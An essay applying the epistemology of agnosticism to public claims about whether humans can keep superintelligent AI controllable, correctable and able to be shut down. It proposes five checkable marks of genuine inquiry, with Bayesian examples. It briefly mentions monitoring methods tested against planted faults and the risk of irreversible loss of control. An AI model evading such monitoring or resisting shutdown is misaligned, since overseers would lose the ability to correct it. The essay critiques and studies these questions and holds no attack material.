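# Grounded and ungrounded agnosticism as a test of public positions on AI safety

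## What makes agnosticism grounded or ungrounded

To be agnostic about a question is to understand it and refrain from both believing and disbelieving an answer to it. The biologist Thomas Huxley introduced the word in 1869 to describe his own view of spiritual matters, and in everyday speech it still mostly concerns God. Philosophers use it for questions of any kind. A juror can be agnostic about whether a defendant is guilty, and an engineer about whether a bridge will last the century. Since the early 2010s, philosophers have produced a small literature on what agnosticism is, how it differs from having no opinion, and how it relates to inquiry.

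Suppose a reporter asks two people whether humans could control a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both reply "can't say". One is a researcher who has worked on the problem for ten years, tested several proposed methods of control and found that some fail. The other is an onlooker who follows the news and understands the question but has never looked into it. Both replies may be honest, but anyone deciding how much to worry about superintelligence would want to know which one came from the researcher.

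Ferrari and Incurvati (2021), in *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, gave the difference a name. The researcher's agnosticism is grounded and the onlooker's is ungrounded.

### The attitude and its grounds

Their account starts from the idea of a complete answer, one that resolves the question. "Alice and Bob" is a complete answer to "Who went to the cinema?", but "Alice or Bob" leaves open which of them went. A yes-or-no question normally has two complete answers, and the agnostic refrains from believing either. To refrain from something, a person must consider it and commit herself to not doing it. The agnostic is therefore committed to not committing herself to the proposition's truth or its falsity. This distinguishes her from a stone, which also has no beliefs about superintelligence, and from a person who has never thought about the question.

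The agnostic must also understand the question. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, pointed out that cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, yet it would be absurd to call them agnostic about it. Ferrari and Incurvati agree. A caveman would naturally respond with something like "What?!", whereas a person who says "can't say" signals that she understands what the question is about and roughly what an answer would look like.

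None of this settles how she came to hold the attitude, so Ferrari and Incurvati distinguish an attitude from a stance, which also includes the person's view of her own grounds and of whether the matter can be known at all. Grounds come from inquiry, the practice of gathering and assessing evidence to answer a question. A person counts as inquiring if she makes a serious attempt to gather relevant evidence and can thereby rule out at least some possible answers. Someone who has established that John is not at home has inquired into whether he is at the cinema, even if she still can't say where he is.

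The case of John suggests that an inquirer can satisfy the definition by excluding particular ways for the answer to be "no". The researcher in the opening example has done something similar. By showing that a method of control fails, she rules out one way for the answer to be "yes", but the question stays open. This reading is more sensible than a strict one, under which the definition can seem impossible for an agnostic to satisfy. A yes-or-no question has only two complete answers, so anyone who excluded one of them would have settled the question.

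For Ferrari and Incurvati, the grounds for agnosticism can include evidence for a proposition, evidence against it, and evidence that there is not enough evidence. Someone who surveys a field and finds that its data do not bear on the question therefore has a reason for agnosticism, unlike someone who never looked. The inquirer does not have to care about the answer, as long as she investigates the question properly.

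Their main illustration, adapted from one of Friedman's, is whether Donald Trump has more than 100,000 hairs on his head. One person says "can't say" because she has better things to do than find out. She knows how to find out (cut off the hairs and count them) but hasn't tried, so her agnosticism is ungrounded. Another person looks at pictures of people with an average quantity of hair, judges that Trump is more or less in that range, and then says "can't say". She has the same attitude as the first person, but her agnosticism is grounded.

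Ferrari and Incurvati argue that an idle person, who has not looked into a question, can still be agnostic about it. They defend this by comparing agnosticism with belief. People plainly hold beliefs without grounds, and few philosophers would define belief as the product of inquiry, so it would be odd to define agnosticism that way. Their example of an ungrounded believer is the fideist, who believes in God without having inquired and thinks that no inquiry could help. Believers can therefore fail to inquire just as agnostics can, and someone who confidently announces that superintelligence will be easy to control may have no better grounds than the idle agnostic.

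One can tell the two stances apart in conversation by asking speakers whether they have inquired into the matter. A speaker who says yes expresses grounded agnosticism, and one who says no expresses the ungrounded kind. But a speaker can express a stance without holding it. Ferrari and Incurvati observe that a person can say "can't say" about whether Maria is at home while privately believing that she is. Similarly, a speaker can claim to have inquired after reading only two articles, or without reading anything. This matters much more when a company is addressing the public and benefits from seeming thoughtful than it does among friends.

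It is also unclear how much inquiry is enough for agnosticism to be grounded. Ferrari and Incurvati call this "a tricky matter" and decline to discuss it, assuming only that the grounded agnostic has gathered some relevant evidence. Anyone who wants to use the distinction as a public test has to set their own threshold.

### What the agnostic expects from more inquiry

A grounded agnostic can then ask whether further inquiry will settle the question. She can again answer yes, no or can't say, and Ferrari and Incurvati name a stance for each answer.

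Optimistic agnostics expect an answer. In mathematics, for example, a "Gödelian optimist" holds that every unambiguous proposition of a given theory is ultimately decidable. The optimist takes no side on a proposition that nobody has proved or disproved, but insists that it can be decided.

Hesitant agnostics do not know whether an answer will come. Many religious agnostics are hesitant in this sense, since their evidence does not settle whether God exists and does not rule out that someone might find out. Mathematical intuitionists, who tie the truth of a statement to the existence of a proof, take the same view of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture had been neither proved nor disproved when Ferrari and Incurvati wrote, so intuitionists withheld judgment while allowing that a proof or disproof might turn up.

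Pessimistic agnostics hold that no further evidence will settle the matter. Some religious agnostics think this about God, and some of them hold that God either exists or does not but that people cannot know which. Similarly, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, and no one will ever discover which. Other pessimists conclude that there is no fact to discover. The mathematician Joel Hamkins takes this position on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, because he thinks mathematicians would have good reason to reject any new axiom that settled it either way. Both forms of pessimism end the inquiry, because a person with solid evidence that there is nothing more to find would be irrational to go on looking.

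Each of these stances adds a claim to "can't say", and that claim needs its own support. "We don't know yet, but research will tell us" includes a prediction about research. An onlooker who says nobody will ever know about superintelligence is making quite a strong claim about the limits of evidence. Ferrari and Incurvati reserve the three stances for people who have inquired, but people who haven't can say the same things.

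In *Committing to Indecision*, Wagner (2024) describes two people much like the speakers. Undecided Uriah is an amateur astronomer who has been reading online about what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang, and no theory has convinced him so far. Agnostic Agnes is a physicist who has falsified some of the competing theories over several decades and has concluded that science will never establish the answer. Agnes is clearly a grounded, pessimistic agnostic. Uriah is harder to place, since he has read a fair amount but does not seem to have ruled anything out.

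For Wagner, the important difference is that Agnes's work led her to commit to indecision, while Uriah simply has not made up his mind. He has no reasons for his indecision, so a critic has nothing to undermine and can only offer him a good reason to believe one of the answers. Agnes has an argument about what science can establish. If someone refuted it, she would be roughly where Uriah is now. Grounded agnosticism is therefore easier to attack, and this seems to be a large part of what makes it worth hearing.

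Grounded agnosticism can also guide action. Ferrari (2022), in *Disagreement and suspended judgement*, imagines three equally competent detectives who have investigated whether Mike is a murderer. Brigitte believes he is, Diana believes he is not, and Sarah suspends judgment. Sarah disagrees with both colleagues, and she can tell the jury that the case is not settled and that Mike should stay in custody during a more thorough investigation. A passer-by who had never heard of Mike could also say "I don't know", but no court would take that as a sign that the case was unsettled.

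### Rival accounts of the person who has never looked

Some philosophers would deny that the onlooker is agnostic in any interesting sense. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Inquiring, for Friedman, is a state of mind much like curiosity, and it doesn't require an active search for evidence. The question is on the person's agenda, she would like to settle it, and she is at least minimally alert to information that bears on it. Friedman finds a hint of this link between suspending judgment and inquiring in the word "suspend", since officials suspend a match for rain only when they mean to resume it, and otherwise they cancel it.

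On this view, a person can say "I don't know" without suspending judgment. If she shrugs off a question and never thinks of it again, she may have no attitude toward it. Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, calls this the null state, in which the person neither believes any of the answers nor suspends judgment.

On Friedman's account, whether someone is suspending judgment depends on how she is oriented toward the question now, not on her past work. If the reporter's question interests the onlooker and she would like to know the answer, she is suspending judgment even though she has no evidence. If the researcher burns out and loses all interest in AI, she enters the null state despite her ten years of work. Friedman holds that suspended judgment comes at the start of an inquiry, when a person opens a question in thought, and explicitly rejects the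 view that it is the inquiry's output.

An obvious problem is that an agnostic can have a good reason to stop looking. Ferrari and Incurvati raise this objection with their pessimists, and Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, makes a similar case for someone who finds the evidence insufficient and decides not to inquire. Friedman replies that a detective who has exhausted every lead on how a thief left a building can sensibly remain curious about it, so the inquiring attitude can outlast the active search. That is plausible for the detective, but less so for someone who has lost interest because she thinks she has shown a question to be unanswerable. It seems strained to say that such a person has no position. In judging public statements, it also matters that research usually leaves traces, while curiosity often leaves none.

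Archer, in *The Attitude of Agnosticism*, instead ties agnosticism to evidence. On this account, agnosticism is the rationally appropriate response when a person has competently considered her evidence and it establishes neither the truth nor the falsity of a proposition. The onlooker can still be agnostic. Archer insists that a satisfactory account must allow for agnosticism without prior deliberation, partly because of Bertrand Russell's puzzle that the world might have begun five minutes ago with everyone's attitudes already in place. But the onlooker hasn't competently considered her evidence, so her agnosticism isn't a fitting response to it. This verdict is close to Ferrari and Incurvati's, though Archer builds into the point of agnosticism what they treat as a feature that only some agnostics have.

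McGrath's *Being Neutral* takes a different approach and distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. Agnosticism is a middling state of confidence, too weak for belief and too strong for disbelief. Suspending judgment is putting it off until later or until some condition holds, and inquiry is aiming to find out. For example, an employee comparing two insurance plans at midnight has a reason to suspend judgment until the morning, because she is tired now and will be fresh then, but that is no reason for middling confidence about the plans. An American with no interest in football may be agnostic about whether Manchester United or Chelsea has the better goalkeeper without suspending judgment, since she has no plan to return to the question.

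McGrath also allows for stored agnosticism, which a person keeps without thinking about it, for instance about a colleague's middle name. Ferrari and Incurvati accept this only if the person has thought about the question at some point. Otherwise, they object, everyone would have endless attitudes to questions they have never thought about.

When the onlooker answers "can't say", she may have some middling confidence that people could control a superintelligence, which on McGrath's account makes her agnostic, whatever her confidence rests on. Or she may be like McGrath's student, who opens a neuroscience textbook on the first day of the course, reads a question about neurotransmitters and depression, and would feel silly having any degree of confidence at all. McGrath's account doesn't count that student as even agnostic, but she could also answer "can't say", so we can't tell from that answer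 alone whether the onlooker has an opinion.

In another of McGrath's examples, a politician suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes. The politician might have read a great deal about the climate, but agnosticism is grounded only if it results from such inquiry. Incentives can also favor a definite view. Archer, an evangelical pastor in Trinidad and Tobago, came to doubt God's existence and lost the ministry and many friends by saying so. People who lose something by professing ignorance are less likely to be doing it for convenience, but the loss is not evidence that their agnosticism is well founded.

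In *Agnosticism*, Oppy describes people who have never considered a question as innocent. He asks his readers to consider the claim that his youngest daughter is engaged. They were innocent of the claim before reading it, and presumably became agnostic as soon as they did. This change required no research, and it was reasonable because they had no reason to think the claim true or false. The onlooker becomes agnostic just as quickly when she first hears the question about superintelligence, and her agnosticism is reasonable too, as ungrounded agnosticism often is.

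The onlooker goes wrong when she treats her own ignorance as everyone's. Oppy notes that he can suspend judgment on whether you had Weetbix for breakfast, but that it would be absurd for him to think that you could not know. The same holds for harder questions, such as whether people can control superintelligence. The onlooker is the best authority on whether she herself knows the answer, but she cannot responsibly say "we don't know" without finding out what other people have learned, because that is a claim about the state of human knowledge.

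### An agnostic who publishes the grounds

McClelland (2024) offers a good example of grounded agnosticism from a neighboring debate, over whether an AI could have conscious experiences. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* concludes from two premises that the evidence does not permit a verdict. The first is that nobody has a deep explanation of consciousness, meaning an account of why a given process comes with experience rather than occurring without any. The second is that without such an explanation, nobody can justify a verdict on a hypothetical future AI that displays all the features scientists currently propose as markers of consciousness.

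The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Researchers have learned what they know about consciousness from living organisms. According to one leading theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. Experiments on people may support this theory, and scientists can cautiously extend it to other animals. But they cannot tell from such experiments whether broadcasting would be enough to make a machine conscious, or whether it produces consciousness only in living things. McClelland calls this obstacle an epistemic wall and argues that both sides of the debate rely on faith to get past it.

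McClelland separates agnosticism from ordinary uncertainty. Many writers admit to being uncertain and then cautiously lean one way, whereas McClelland thinks the evidence warrants no leaning at all, because there is no real evidence to weigh rather than evidence that is evenly balanced. This is the sort of ground Ferrari and Incurvati mean by evidence of insufficient evidence. The claim does not cover the AI systems of 2024, about which the paper finds doubts well founded, and it does not say that the question can never be answered. McClelland's position is "hard-ish" agnosticism, which holds that there are serious obstacles to knowledge, that they may or may not prove surmountable, and that there is no good reason to expect a breakthrough. In Ferrari and Incurvati's terms, this is hesitant agnosticism with a pessimistic lean.

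A critic of McClelland's argument might say that the standard of evidence is too high, or that a theory which works across many species deserves some credence for machines. The critic knows which premise to dispute because McClelland has set them out, whereas someone who says only "can't say" gives no premises to dispute.

### Which question about control?

The reporter asked the two speakers a loose question. A more exact version, about long-run controllability, is whether people can keep AI systems much more capable than themselves correctable and safe indefinitely, not only at release. A system is correctable if people can find its faults, change it and switch it off. "Indefinitely" matters because good behavior in the months after a launch is weak evidence of how the system will behave under later conditions, or how its more capable successors will behave.

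Even this version combines three questions: whether such control is possible in principle, by any method; whether it is achievable with known methods or extensions of them; and whether it is achievable in time, so that people have adequate methods and use them before the systems that require them exist.

The three answers only partly constrain one another. If control is impossible in principle, the other two answers are also no. But even if known methods are inadequate today, someone could still find better ones in time. A company could also have an adequate method and not use it because it was slow or expensive.

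The three questions also require different work. Theoretical argument helps mainly with what is possible in principle. Experiments on existing systems are evidence about known methods, to the extent that future systems resemble present ones. Judging whether adequate methods will arrive in time requires forecasts about research, money and competition, which a specialist in testing AI systems may never have studied. A person can be a grounded agnostic about one question and an onlooker on another. The researcher's ten years of experiments support her "can't say" about known methods far better than they support any view she has on timing.

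Ferrari and Incurvati suggest that their framework could cover partial agnosticism, as when someone says that Bob and Carla went to the cinema and that she does not know who else did. Similarly, a speaker might believe that controlling superintelligence is possible in principle, disbelieve that known methods are sufficient, and be agnostic about whether better ones will come in time. Saying only "We don't know whether superintelligence is controllable" leaves out these distinctions.

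The prospects for evidence also differ. Events will eventually provide evidence about timing, so it is easy to be an optimistic agnostic about that question, but the decisive evidence may arrive too late for anyone to use. The evidence is also likely to be lopsided, because a single irreversible loss of control would show that people had not managed it in time, but no number of safe years would show that they had managed it indefinitely.

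## How to test whether a public "we don't know" rests on inquiry

Ferrari and Incurvati tell the two kinds of agnostic apart by asking the speaker whether she has inquired. This fails for public statements, because the speaker is often the person who gains most from answering "yes". The test described here borrows their distinction but replaces the speaker's word with five marks of inquiry that an outsider can check. Ferrari and Incurvati do not themselves discuss AI or propose auditing anyone.

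A speaker can truthfully say "we don't know" because she has avoided finding out, so her word alone may be weak evidence of inquiry. In *The Unknowers*, McGoey (2019) describes how company and political leaders plead ignorance to avoid blame, a practice that courts have known as the "Ostrich Instruction" since the 1860s. In an interview with New Humanist, McGoey defined strategic ignorance as the ability to exploit unknowns to gain or keep power.

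Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this in experiments where a participant chooses between payouts for herself and a partner. In one setting she sees what each choice would give the partner, and in the other she sees it only if she asks. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided the information although they could easily have obtained it. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports that the share choosing what was best for the partner fell from 55 to 39 percent.

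Some of those participants may not have bothered to ask, but Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with people seeking an excuse that protects their self-image. *You Oughta Know* adds a second motive, plausible deniability. These findings give a reason to be careful with "we don't know" when the speaker could have found out more and would have found the answer inconvenient, though they don't show that any AI developer avoids information.

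### Five marks of inquiry

1. The speaker states the question precisely.
2. She cites evidence that rules something out.
3. She answers the strongest arguments on each side.
4. She says what would settle the matter, or why nothing would.
5. Her spending and conduct fit the uncertainty she professes.

Precision comes first because the other marks depend on it. A person or company that shifts, without noticing, between the questions of whether AI can be controlled in principle, with known methods, or in time has probably not investigated any of them very far.

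The second mark of inquiry comes from Ferrari and Incurvati's requirement that an inquirer be able to exclude some possibilities. A developer meets this requirement by reporting, for example, that its engineers planted faults in a model and that a certain monitoring method missed most of them. Citing many references isn't enough if they are all compatible with one another.

The speaker must also apply the same standard of evidence here as elsewhere. Taliaferro (2024), in *The Virtues and Vices of Agnosticism*, warns against selective agnosticism, in which a person calls one claim unknown by a standard that would equally undermine claims she accepts. His example is someone who says she doesn't know the cause of climate change, for reasons that would also prevent her from knowing that some politician has integrity. A company that calls forecasts of AI's dangers too speculative to assess, but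 publishes confident forecasts of its benefits, is open to the same criticism.

The third mark guards against ignoring critics. Simion, in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. Jones, a young physicist eager for praise, reads a paper to his colleagues. A senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but Jones can't tolerate criticism and pays so little attention that he never hears it. Simion holds that Jones is no longer justified in believing his result, at least not as confidently as before. An agnostic has two sets of critics to listen to, those who think the answer is yes and those who think it is no, and she can easily look neutral while ignoring both.

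Under the fourth mark, what a speaker should say depends on what she expects from more research. An optimistic agnostic should be able to name the research she expects to answer the question. A pessimistic one should explain why no evidence could help. A hesitant one may not know what would settle the question, but she can usually name a result that would make her lean one way. Such statements are useful partly because other people can hold the speaker to them. If the result she named arrives and she then asks for something else, her agnosticism starts to look like a policy she keeps regardless of the evidence.

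Conduct is the hardest mark to interpret. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, points out that a person who has considered a question, doesn't know what to believe and acts anyway is "taking a chance", unlike someone who never thought about it. The test is therefore whether the speaker behaves like someone who knows she is taking a chance. She might pay for research, check before each irreversible step, and keep the means to stop. If she acts exactly as she would if she were sure all was well, her professed uncertainty has no visible effect.

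A developer might be truly unsure whether its future systems will be controllable and build them anyway because it expects less careful rivals to do so first. This position is coherent, but it rests on a separate argument that the developer needs to make and defend.

Conduct can also reveal more conviction than a speaker admits. Taliaferro imagines someone who sees what looks like the sadistic beating of animals, professes not to know whether any cruelty is taking place, and then intervenes at great personal sacrifice. The rescue suggests that her agnosticism was not genuine. That inference needs care, because people insure their houses without believing that they will burn down. Heavy spending on safety is consistent with both real uncertainty and a privately held fear, so it isn't enough to show which one a speaker has. The opposite mismatch is easier to interpret. Taliaferro calls it "self-serving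 agnosticism" when someone avoids the expense of helping by professing not to know whether well-documented atrocities are happening.

It isn't obvious that a company can be agnostic, because its researchers may be alarmed, its sales staff untroubled and its board divided. In *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, Alvesson (2022) does not assume that organizations have a single strategic intent directed from the top, and contrasts this approach with work on tobacco companies. People inside an organization may ignore awkward signs without anyone deciding that they should.

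Ferrari and Incurvati's account describes attitudes by the commitments that come with them, not by their psychology. A company can take on commitments in a signed policy or a published plan, whatever its employees privately think. The test therefore applies to the company's official position and the research and spending behind it. A chief executive's remark in an interview counts as the executive's own position unless the company has adopted it. Where official documents conflict with each other, or with what the company does, an assessor can report the conflict as a finding without deciding what the company believes.

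The marks help a reader judge how much weight to give a public "we don't know", not whether it is true. Using them to judge its truth would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a claim because of its origin. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, by Flores and Woodard, gives an example of the difference. Claire gets all her nutrition news from one outlet that favors fad diets. This month it recommends putting coconut oil in coffee, which the science in the example happens to support. Claire is right, but Flores and Woodard think that anyone who learned about her source would trust her less on nutrition. Similarly, an onlooker who announces that nobody knows whether superintelligence is controllable may be correct. Her lack of inquiry is a reason to give her announcement little weight, but it is no evidence that somebody does know.

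### The same probability on different evidence

Two people can be equally unsure while one of them has far more evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) as the weight of evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but either way it adds weight, because the judgment then rests on more evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later studied a related property, resilience, which is how stable a probability remains as new information arrives.

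Suppose two engineers are estimating how often a machine's shutdown procedure works. The first has never seen a trial and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second started with the same belief but has since watched 98 trials, 49 of which succeeded. Statisticians describe beliefs like these with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), in which *a* grows by one with every success and *b* by one with every failure. The first engineer's distribution is Beta(1, 1) and the second's is Beta(50, 50). Each engineer's probability that the next trial will succeed is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.5 for both.

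Both engineers then watch the procedure succeed five times in a row. The first engineer's estimate rises to 6/7, or 0.857. The second's rises to 55/105, or 0.524, and would have needed 250 straight successes to reach 0.857. Before the five trials, a reporter who asked each engineer for a probability would have heard the same number. The reporter would have done better to ask what they had seen, or how much five successes would change their minds.

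Long-run controllability differs greatly from this example because nobody can run a hundred trials of keeping superintelligence under control indefinitely, so no developer can honestly report a beta distribution for it. The example shows only why a test of agnosticism has to examine the evidence as well as the degree of confidence, which is the reason for the second and fourth marks.

Resilience can also mislead an auditor. An engineer who has watched nothing could adopt Beta(50, 50) because she dislikes changing her mind, and five successes would move her just as little. But someone whose agnosticism is grounded in the lack of relevant evidence, as McClelland's is about machine consciousness, should change their view substantially when such evidence first appears. An auditor who treated resilience as a sign of inquiry would rate the engineer above that person.

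### What a cheap mark proves

Anyone can cite papers. Publishing a result that damages one's own product is a different matter, and fewer people do it without having looked into the question. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the claim that a speaker's agnosticism is grounded and *M* the observation that she shows a certain mark. Then

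P(*G* | *M*) = P(*M* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*M* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*M* | not *G*) P(not *G*)].

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a reader initially thinks the speaker is as likely to have inquired as not, so P(*G*) is 0.5. Suppose also that 80 percent of speakers who have inquired show a mark that is easy to produce, such as a list of references, and so do 40 percent of those who haven't. Seeing the mark raises the probability of inquiry to 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. If another mark is harder to produce, and 40 percent of inquirers but only 5 percent of the others show it, seeing that mark alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.200/0.225, or 0.89.

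| Mark | Inquirers who show it | Others who show it | Probability of inquiry if present | Probability of inquiry if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Costly | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

A mark that is hard to fake is stronger evidence of inquiry than one that is easy to fake, even though fewer genuine inquirers show it. The hard-to-fake mark is 8 times as common among genuine inquirers as among people who have not inquired, and the easy-to-fake mark is only twice as common. Three independent easy-to-fake marks would together be as strong as one hard-to-fake mark, since 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. But they are seldom independent. One communications team can produce a precise question, a bibliography and a paragraph on each side's arguments in the same week, and a reader who multiplied the ratios would count that team's work three times.

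Some speakers sacrifice more than others to show the same mark of inquiry. A large safety budget may be a small sacrifice for a rich company, and a blunt admission of ignorance may be a large one for a company that is raising money. A mark should always be judged by how likely that particular speaker would have been to do the same thing without having inquired.

A developer may have good evidence about the control of its systems and good reasons not to publish it, for instance because the details would help someone break its safeguards. The last column of the table shows that the absence of a mark that is hard to produce lowers the probability of inquiry only from 0.5 to 0.39, so a reader should not conclude much from it. The absence of a mark that is easy to produce lowers it to 0.25. This seems right, because a company can say exactly which question it is unsure about, or what kind of result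 would change its mind, without giving away secrets.

A company that says its grounds are confidential has not shown that its agnosticism is grounded, though it may be. To provide some evidence that it is, the company can let outside experts read the research in confidence and report whether it supports the public statement, or it can publish its methods and withhold the dangerous details. Outside readers would still have to trust the experts, which is easier if the company did not choose them all.

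Inquiry staged for show is harder to deal with. Tobacco companies paid for research for decades while telling the public that nobody had proved that smoking caused cancer. Much of that research was real, and the companies could have pointed to spending, publications and open questions. A test of this kind also encourages staging, because if speakers learn that auditors look for a certain mark that is hard to produce, more of them will find a way to produce it without inquiring. If the share of non-inquirers who show the mark rises from 5 to 30 percent, the same calculation gives 0.57, and the mark becomes almost uninformative.

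Some features of a real inquiry are hard to fake for long. It sometimes produces results its sponsor didn't want, and the sponsor publishes them. The answers to its questions could also affect what the sponsor does. A research program that studies everything except the disputed point may be large and still be a pretense. If a company said in advance what evidence would settle the question, readers can check whether it kept to that standard when the evidence came in. A sponsor who wants the question to stay open has to keep raising the standard of proof, and readers can compare each new standard with the sponsor's earlier statements.

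### How much inquiry a speaker owes

A public test also needs a threshold for how much inquiry is enough, which Ferrari and Incurvati leave open. This report proposes that the inquiry a speaker owes grows with the stakes, her power to act on the question, and how easily she could learn more.

The classic case for such a duty is in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the mathematician W. K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. It has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has come home safely many times, trusts in Providence and becomes sincerely convinced that the voyage is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him, and added that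 he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Clifford's shipowner believes that his ship is seaworthy. If he had instead said "I can't tell whether she's seaworthy" and sent her out anyway, he would have been more honest with himself, but the passengers would have been in the same danger. He would still have had a duty to have the ship inspected, and his agnosticism would arguably have made the need for an inspection plainer.

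Many philosophers accept that the shipowner did wrong but deny that he was irrational. On their view, rationality concerns how a person responds to the evidence she has, and any duty to gather more is practical or moral. Flores and Woodard quote Stewart Cohen, who says that a requirement to seek out evidence would "conflate rationality with curiosity", and Brian Hedden, who remarks that nobody is rationally required to spend the rest of their days reading Wikipedia.

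Flores and Woodard reply that such a duty can be real even if other demands usually outweigh it. They also argue that gathering evidence is not so different from responding to it, since drawing the right conclusion from a large body of information takes effort too. In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, McWilliams makes a similar point against philosophers who recognize only a duty to fit belief to evidence. When the evidence is complex, a person can't fit belief to it without reflecting, and reflecting is sometimes a way of gathering more evidence. The literature on AI control is surely complex enough for this to apply.

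Flores and Woodard argue mainly that people routinely criticize others for gathering evidence badly, and that they do so by trusting them less, just as they do with people who reason badly. That is a good reason to count evidence-gathering as part of rationality. But it makes little difference to auditing public statements whether the duty to gather evidence is a duty of rationality or only a moral one, because a company whose decisions affect millions of people has the duty either way.

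Guerrero shows how the duty to inquire grows with the stakes. Jack and Jill each want to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's residents, so it's enough for him to knock, put his head in and shout a few times. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she might have to check every room, perhaps twice. They could have the same evidence, but Jill has to inquire more because of what she is going to do. Guerrero extends this to people who have no belief either way, if they use that lack of belief to justify an action, so Jill can't defend herself by saying that she never believed the house was empty.

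How much someone should find out depends on their power to act as well as their stake in the answer. Everyone has a stake in whether superintelligence is controllable, but most people can do very little about it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes duties of inquiry as enabling people to fulfill their other duties, so someone with few duties in an area has less to find out. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) opens with a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs the standard resuscitation procedure. The infant dies, but would have survived the procedure designed for infants. Anne doesn't know that procedure because she left her training early to smoke, aware that she might miss something important. A bather who had never heard of the procedure would have had less of a duty to learn it, because saving lives at the pool wasn't the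 bather's job.

Another of Guerrero's examples concerns how easily someone could learn more. A dogsitter believes, on the authority of Descartes, that dogs feel no pain, and he regularly rolls a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail to avoid a slightly longer walk. Magazines on his coffee table explain in detail why he is wrong, and he could call a friend who has studied animal psychology. He has thought about checking but hasn't done so. It is hard to think of anything that would excuse his ignorance. Someone in a country with no books on the subject and no one to ask would deserve more patience.

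Inquiry always takes time and effort, though, and it can be sensible to stop. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that much of what looks like bad thinking is rational for people with limited time and memory, and that wanting to avoid mental clutter can be a reason not to pursue more evidence. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh likewise accepts that a person can reasonably suspend judgment because she hasn't had time to go through the evidence or lacks the expertise to assess it. Most people who say "can't say" about superintelligence are in this position. They have done nothing wrong, and need only admit to their listeners that they haven't looked into it.

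These considerations roughly rank speakers by how much inquiry they owe. A private citizen owes almost none. A commentator with a large audience has some influence and can read the main arguments in a few weeks, so it is fair to expect precision and replies to the best opponents, but not experiments. A developer is in Jill's position because it is deciding whether to build the systems in question, can run tests on them that no outsider can, and employs people who know how. It owes original research, so a "we don't know" that would be adequate from a commentator may be inadequate from a developer.

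If no company has investigated a question, the industry's shared ignorance does not prove that investigating it was difficult. A developer might still defend itself by saying that the whole industry is equally ignorant. Guerrero considers a similar defense of an ancient slaveholder whose contemporaries also saw nothing wrong with slavery, and finds innocence by association no more compelling than guilt by association.

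People can rely on others for some of the inquiry they owe. Guerrero describes a president deciding whether to sign a bill. She consults political scientists, economists, natural scientists and other specialists about its consequences, takes advice from moral experts, and deliberates for as long as she can. She signs, and the bill does harm that none of them could have foreseen. Guerrero finds her blameless. In the same way, a minister or a journalist can be a grounded agnostic about AI control based on other people's research.

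A speaker who relies on other people's inquiry should say whose, so that readers can apply the five marks to those people. Flores and Woodard describe a man called Gabe who says there are fewer jobs in finance this year because he read it in an out-of-date magazine in his therapist's office. Gabe also defers to a source, but he hasn't checked whether it deserves his trust. Deference is harder when experts disagree, as they do about AI. To learn that the question is open, a speaker has to consult more than the experts whose views she likes. If she has followed the disagreement, she can report what the two sides disagree about.

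A low result on the test also does not by itself show that a speaker is to blame for her ignorance. The *Routledge Encyclopedia* describes two rival views of when ignorance is blameworthy. One holds that people are to blame only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better, and the other that they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The marks give some evidence of how much a speaker has inquired, but very little of what she was aware of or cared about.

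### Confident claims

Simion observes that epistemologists long treated suspending judgment as the safe option, and argues that they were wrong. Suspending judgment is also an attitude toward a question, and it needs justification just as belief does. This gives auditors equal reason to test agnostics and everyone else. If they examined only those who profess uncertainty, a company could escape the test by claiming to be sure, and the audit would reward dogmatism while punishing people for admitting doubt.

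Confident people can also differ in the weight of evidence behind their estimates, as the two engineers do. Suppose two other engineers both put the chance of a successful shutdown at 0.9, one with a Beta(9, 1) distribution and the other with Beta(90, 10). After five failures, the first engineer's estimate falls to 9/15, or 0.6, and the second's to 90/105, or 0.857. A listener who heard only "90 percent" from both could not have told whose estimate would fall further.

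The five marks also apply to confident claims with little change, except that the second becomes stricter. An agnostic needs evidence that excludes some possibilities. Someone who says that people will be able to control superintelligence needs evidence against every serious way control could fail, and someone who says that they never will needs evidence against every method that might succeed. Each should also be able to name a finding that would make them less sure. The fifth mark is whether they act on what they claim to know. A developer that is certain its systems will remain under control has little reason to refuse outside inspection of the evidence, or to seek legal protection against the consequences of losing control.

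## Whether long-run control is possible: the arguments and the replies

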